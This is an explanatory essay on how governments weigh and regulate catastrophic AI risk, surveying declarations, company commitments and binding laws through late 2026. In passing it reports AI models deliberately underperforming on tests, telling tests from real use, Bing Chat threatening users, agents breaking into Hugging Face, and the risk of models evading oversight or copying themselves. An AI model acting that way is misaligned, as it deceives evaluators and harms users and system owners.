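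Managers could have delayed Challenger's launch until the weather warmed up, and astronomers could keep measuring the path of the asteroid YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI is like the risk from the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation will not reveal what leaders will do. But some of the uncertainty about AI is like the uncertainty about nuclear war, because AI risk also depends on how companies and governments behave.

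A longer list of cases would not give a reliable success rate, because people are more likely to remember warnings that proved right. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, governments ignore them all, and 20 prove right. Historians write about all 20 disasters but only 5 of the 980 warnings that came to nothing. A reader of those histories would conclude that 80 per cent of warnings are right, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

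The historical record is also biased in the other direction. If a government heeds a warning and prevents the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. And if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Historical cases are better for showing how people misread evidence than for estimating how likely an AI disaster is.

### Precaution and tiny chances

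People who favour precaution think that a government need not prove a danger before guarding against it. The title of *Big bang, low bar* sums up the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the less it should take for people to treat a risk seriously. The argument is most persuasive for irreversible harm, because societies usually make technology safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors.

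A strict version puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as regulators require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, some risk management schemes already call for evidence of safety before a release. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet give a robust numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A demand for proof could therefore amount to a ban. A ban would also harm people if it delayed a treatment that the system would have helped to find, and a principle of avoiding every possible catastrophe doesn't help governments choose when every option risks one.

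Precaution can also lead to absurd results when the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss in the example were a trillion units, the rule would be worth 50 times its cost even if the yearly chance of disaster were one in ten billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward later. Pascal doubts him, but the stranger can always raise the reward until it outweighs the doubt. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger uses research on existential risk to the same effect. A government that reasoned this way would have to pay for any precaution if someone described a terrible enough disaster. It would also find equally good arguments against every precaution, since any rule might have a tiny chance of blocking an invention that would have saved humanity.

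This is a good reason to distrust arguments that multiply huge numbers by tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to every small chance. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. Even the lower estimate in the example is a hundred times greater than that. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent is therefore not falling for Pascal's mugging, though the estimate may be wrong.

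### Evidence first

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, an investor at the firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risk.

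Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers proposed a more careful version that year. They asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only where policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, as Casper and colleagues quote them. They wanted researchers and officials to list AI's risks, study the marginal risk of each, list possible responses, and draw up a plan that matched responses to different conditions. All 17, with three others, published an article on the same theme in *Science* in 2025. Several of them also worked with Newsom's administration, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

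The best argument for evidence first is that people who do not know how a harm would come about cannot aim a rule at it. A badly aimed rule uses up money and political attention and makes the public feel safer than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor add a democratic argument: the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. (The people whom an AI disaster would hurt have not agreed to the risk either.)

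They would rather invest in resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by helping software makers use AI to find flaws. They defended this view again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, against a critic who thought dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons justified restricting what companies may release. *AI is not normal technology* disputes their picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. That supports resilience, because the case for it does not depend on who is right about the technology.

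Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a badly behaved system to fail at unimportant tasks first, and its owners to shut it down and redesign it. Early failures did precede the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not respond to them well enough to prevent it.

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is itself biased. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are easy to measure also get more study. Researchers can catch a model that insults an ethnic group much more easily than one that subtly associates the group with worse jobs. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

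Industries have exploited such gaps before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote him alongside the letter from Lofgren and her colleagues and ask readers to guess which quotation is about AI. They also note that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's article had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The similar wording is even weaker evidence against it, because an honest scientist who lacked evidence would use much the same words as a lobbyist.

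### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' own proposal depends on a distinction between two types of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, while a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to hurry with a process rule, which will reduce that ignorance.

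They list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. The law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals, a power that none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had in February 2025. (A few places, including California, have since passed reporting laws.)

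People who want evidence before rules have grounds to support this proposal, because companies that the law does not require to record dangers have a reason not to look for them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer notices a design flaw and emails a supervisor, the email may later help someone sue. A government that simply waits for evidence may therefore not get it, because lawyers have told people not to write it down.

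Suppose that in the earlier example the government has passed the rule that costs 1 unit a year. Reporting duties would cost another 0.1 units a year and reveal after five years, at a total cost of 0.5 units, whether the danger was 0.01 or 1 per cent. If the danger proved small, the government could repeal the rule and save 0.95 units in each of the remaining 45 years, or about 43 units. At even odds, the expected saving is about 21 units, so reporting duties are worth having even for a government that has already chosen precaution.

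Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if a legislature goes further because of the reports, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, also support transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which makes this one of the few kinds of rule that both sides want.

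But reports prevent harm only if an official reads them, understands them and has the power to act. The UN panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Reporting duties also do not settle what governments should do about dangerous systems in the meantime.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

One way to deal with that gap is to decide now what will happen if a particular piece of evidence appears. Developers call such decisions "if-then commitments". For example, a company may promise to add stronger security, limit access and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Obama's 2016 idea of watching for benchmarks did not specify what to do once they were reached.

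Thresholds let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever reach the dangerous level can accept a strict response because they expect it never to be used. Fixing the response early also protects it from changes of mood. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that disappointment with one product, OpenAI's GPT-5, changed people's views about where AI was heading.

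A threshold has to leave time to respond. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a safeguard takes a year to build, the systems will be able to complete tasks three to eight times longer by the time it is ready. A government would therefore have to set the threshold at between an eighth and a third of the task length it considers dangerous.

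Companies' responses also differ widely. In the 2025 policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta promised not to release a model in its "high" risk category, whereas Microsoft required further review and safeguards. Such policies seldom include numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and there is no standard outside audit of whether companies follow their policies.

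Tests are another weak point. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately done worse on tests. Others do well on tests but badly in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores.

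Many test results will be unclear, so a threshold needs a rule for handling them. The developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 treated an unclear result as a reason to act. A legislature that wrote thresholds into law would have to decide for everyone how to treat such results. Counting them as passes would in effect require evidence of danger before restrictions apply, while counting them as fails would make the law precautionary.

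## What governments have agreed without binding rules

The statements that governments have signed at AI summits are not binding. As of December 2026, Europe, several US states, China and South Korea have binding rules on AI, but the US Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable models.

| Instrument and status | Threat | Duty | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments (2023) | Misuse, security flaws, deception | Test before release, protect models from theft, mark AI-made content | None | None |
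| Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) declarations | Misuse, loss of control | Cooperate on research and testing | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Severe risks from frontier models | Publish a safety policy with risk thresholds | None | None |
| US pre-release review (August 2026) | Cyberattacks, national security | Give officials access for up to 30 days | None | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Serious incidents, loss of control | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts, shutdown mechanisms | None | None |
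| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026) | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Unfair or unsafe decisions, as in hiring or credit | Manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight | Mainly national authorities | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
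| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety policy, report incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed, applies from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025, platform duties since May 2026) | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | Do not publish them; platforms must remove them within 48 hours | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms |
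| China's generative AI measures (2023) and labelling rules (2025) | Illegal content, deception | Assess security, register algorithms, label AI-made content | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Deception, harm from high-impact uses and the largest models | Label AI-made content, manage risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |

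### What a declaration commits a country to

The governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, did not formally consent to be bound, as states usually do by ratifying a treaty. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the two main texts from Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed one, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the other. The signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "plan", but they do not commit to do anything by a date that a court could enforce.

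The ministers were more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley signatories had been. They cited the risk that models might evade human oversight through deception or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies to set the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. China, one of the two leading countries in AI, had affirmed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 behind this more specific text.

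The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no such thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants only took note of the "voluntary commitments" launched at Bletchley and Seoul. Declarations can still have practical effects. The scientific report that Bengio chairs came out of the same process, and Britain and other countries set up institutes to test models, though a government could close its institute without breaking any law.

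On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France issued its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

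Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement. It has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outsiders test its models.

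President Emmanuel Macron named three priorities after talks in Paris with about 50 participants: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). A voluntary agreement can help with alerts, since companies and governments both benefit from hearing about an attack early. It can do much less for accountability, which requires someone who can impose consequences.

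One agreement between governments is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, does not cover national security, and deals more with human rights, democracy and the rule of law than with controlling frontier models.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

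In the summer of 2026, the United States used both voluntary and compulsory methods on the same kind of model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme under which developers could give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

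Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic then disabled both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

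This did not strictly contradict the executive order, which says only that its own section creates no power to license models. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented and reported doubts about its legality. So a US government can already take a model off the market, at least for a while. But it did so through an unpublished order, with no general standard that other developers could follow.

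The voluntary scheme is also secret. Officials showed it to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to release it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, which the public cannot download, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

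The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short. A review at the end of development also cannot prevent earlier accidents. Officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible, according to Axios, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

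### What the binding rules require

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the strictest in the table. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use this power.

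The EU has also moved some of its own deadlines. The National Law Review reported that, under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. Both sets of duties are law, but until they apply, a person treated unfairly because of such software has to rely on older rules about discrimination, data protection and product safety.

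California's law, SB 53, makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes its control. The company decides what the policy contains and is not punished for promising too little, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow the policy. The company may also weaken the policy later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

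In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

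Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills with foreign rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This helps explain why binding rules have changed less than one might expect. They still serve a purpose, because they make companies answerable for dropping practices they could otherwise abandon quietly.

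The size of a penalty also matters. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. For such a company, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is about ten minutes' revenue, and South Korea's maximum of about $20,000 is about 13 seconds' revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If hiding an incident saved the company $50 million, a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the company were certain to be caught. Penalties for several violations can add up, though, and a finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers or help people who sue it.

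The Chinese and Korean rules also bind companies, but they focus on different threats. Chinese providers of public AI services must keep out illegal content and, if their services could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. The government can stop a service that fails to comply, a stronger sanction than any American state has. South Korea asks developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but most of its law concerns labels and high-impact uses, such as medical care and loans.

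### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined over the next year. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered roughly the same issues. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft.

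Those scores measure only what companies disclose. A company might protect its models very well and say nothing about it, since describing its security publicly could help someone steal them. But the public cannot tell such a company from one that does nothing, which is a serious weakness in a promise that nobody has the power to check.

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge because they set a deadline for publishing a document. Twenty companies eventually promised to publish a safety policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The original signatories had until February 2025 to publish. By the end of that year, the evaluation group METR counted 12 of the 20 companies with such policies. Publishing a policy is also easier than keeping the rest of the promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians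 accused Google of breaking its word by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March before it had published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

Companies have done better on government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, had completed more than 40 assessments when SecureWorld published *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Some assessments covered unreleased systems, including some with their safeguards reduced so that testers could look for dangers. By then every major American developer of frontier models had agreed to take part.

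It is hard to tell how voluntary this cooperation is. Forlini reports that after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to another model that month. Both companies had just seen a rival lose two products for 18 days, which gave them a good reason to cooperate. They might have done so anyway, since such testing had begun before the order. Still, high participation may not show that compulsion is unnecessary.

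None of this evidence shows how much the promises changed. Companies would have tested their models to some extent anyway, if only to avoid embarrassment. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not, but nearly all the leading Western developers signed.

### How a warning stalled in the Senate

In 2023 four US senators set out to turn concern about AI into law. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich were Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young were Republicans. They described the result in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Senate roadmap. Their initial list of dangers included "potential doomsday scenarios".

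After three briefings for senators, they held nine forums that autumn with more than 150 experts. The guest list for the first forum had 31 people, 15 of whom worked for technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Union leaders, civil rights groups and researchers also came. The eighth forum covered safeguards against AI's risks.

By the time the roadmap came out in May 2024, the warning had become much weaker. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. On safety, they encouraged companies not to release systems that "cannot meet industry standards", which leaves the standards to industry. They asked committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when compulsory tests before release would be warranted, but did not propose such tests themselves. They also asked committees to define general AI, estimate the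 likelihood and size of the danger, and then work out a policy.

Each request was reasonable, since legislators cannot sensibly regulate something they have not defined. Together, the requests meant that the warning could not lead to any duty until a committee had written the framework, someone had applied it, and a member had then drafted a bill that both chambers passed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) criticised the roadmap within weeks. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, feared that leaving so much to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, and that the November election would disrupt the work. It wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced systems and to let independent auditors block a release. Its fears partly came true. The Republicans won the election, the Congress that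 had held the forums passed no frontier safety law, and Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

The roadmap also asked committees to work out "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". Two years later Congress had still not provided a framework for deciding this, and the Commerce Department decided the matter on its own in a letter to Anthropic.

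### The fight over state laws

During 2025, much of the debate in Congress shifted from what companies should be required to do to whether states could impose those requirements. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, while supporters of state laws see them as the only American rules on frontier safety likely to pass soon.

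In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again to pass a ban in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a $150 million lobbying war over the issue. Both industry and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that supports state laws, spent money, with ARI drawing on donors concerned about AI safety.

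Trump then signed an order on 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so California's and New York's laws still stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

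Several proposals in 2026 combined safety duties with pre-emption of state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make CAISI permanent in law, set rules for frontier developers and override state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

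The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this measure would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the government stop the release of unsafe models. It would also override state laws.

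By then members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). They had also become more willing to regulate, though McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) warned that regulation might not come quickly. Part of the difficulty, according to eNCA, is that AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is split among committees that rarely act together.

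Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously in 2025, so scattered committees and divided parties cannot fully explain its inaction on frontier safety. That law addresses one familiar wrong with identifiable victims, and it gives nobody a reason to worry about losing to China. In January 2026 the Senate also passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Frontier AI risks have fewer identifiable victims, and bills to address them face much richer opponents.

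Pre-emption makes a frontier bill even harder to pass. Companies may accept federal duties in return for freedom from state laws, but supporters of state laws will give them up only for something stronger. A modest bill therefore loses votes among those supporters, while a strict one loses votes on the companies' side. A narrow bill that left state laws alone would avoid this problem but give companies less reason to support it.

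The Democrats' victory in November does not remove the obstacles. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and argues that this favours light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but do not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

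### Enforceable standards or existing law

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to argue for binding federal standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), cited the summer's incidents and the accounts of whistleblowers. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. They made three main demands:

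- the government, not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards;
- independent auditors should examine advanced models before companies use them internally as well as before release;
- federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

The letter's central argument is that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The events of the summer support this, since OpenAI had monitoring tools but did not run them on the test that went wrong. An auditor with legal powers could have required their use. The letter's demand for checks on internal use also addresses the gap in the August review. Even California's law falls short of the letter's standard, because companies write the policies it enforces.

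The signatories overstate their case when they write that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what models can do. Government testers had examined dozens of models, and California already required developers to publish their safety policies. The letter also does not specify what the standards should contain, and an auditor could not measure compliance with a rule that models must be "safe".

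From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that lawmakers are panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspect AI companies want to slow down because the companies are spending so much money, and warn that letting them coordinate could create a cartel. Leading developers were reportedly setting up a body to write their own standards. On this view, a rushed law could protect the companies that already dominate the market.

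Existing law covers a good deal. Families are using product liability law against chatbot companies, regulators can set electricity prices, and fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely claims to have kept a voluntary promise may be breaking the law even though the promise is not binding. Another advantage of these laws is that courts know how to apply them.

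Existing laws are weakest where no person intended the harm. The main federal law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. Trump's June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break in, but an engineer whose AI agent breaks in against instructions may not have intended it. The victim can still sue for negligence, and the threat of damages may make developers more careful. But a lawsuit compensates people after a loss, which is little use if the loss is too large for any company to pay.

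The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. Existing law is suited to harms that are common, limited in size and traceable to someone, such as most fraud. The case for compulsory standards is stronger where a single failure could hurt large numbers of people before any case reached court.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, he described the spread of AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

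The UN secretary-general can propose a framework but cannot impose one, and the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and Trump had rejected robust regulation four days before Guterres spoke. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. If the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, did not ratify it, the treaty could still set rules for companies that want to sell in the countries that did, as the EU's law does for its own market, but it could not limit what developers in the non-ratifying country build at home.

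A year is also very short. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, begins with Guterres's first warning in 2017. The UN took nearly three years to go from an advisory body in 2023 to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. That process produced a forum and a scientific panel, but no rules. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the kind of independent inspection Guterres wants for AI.

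Countries could meet Guterres's deadline more easily with a non-binding framework, such as a common format for incident reports. Such a format would have helped Australia, which learned of the breach of its Medicare portal three months late. Independent oversight is harder to achieve. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to let inspectors in.
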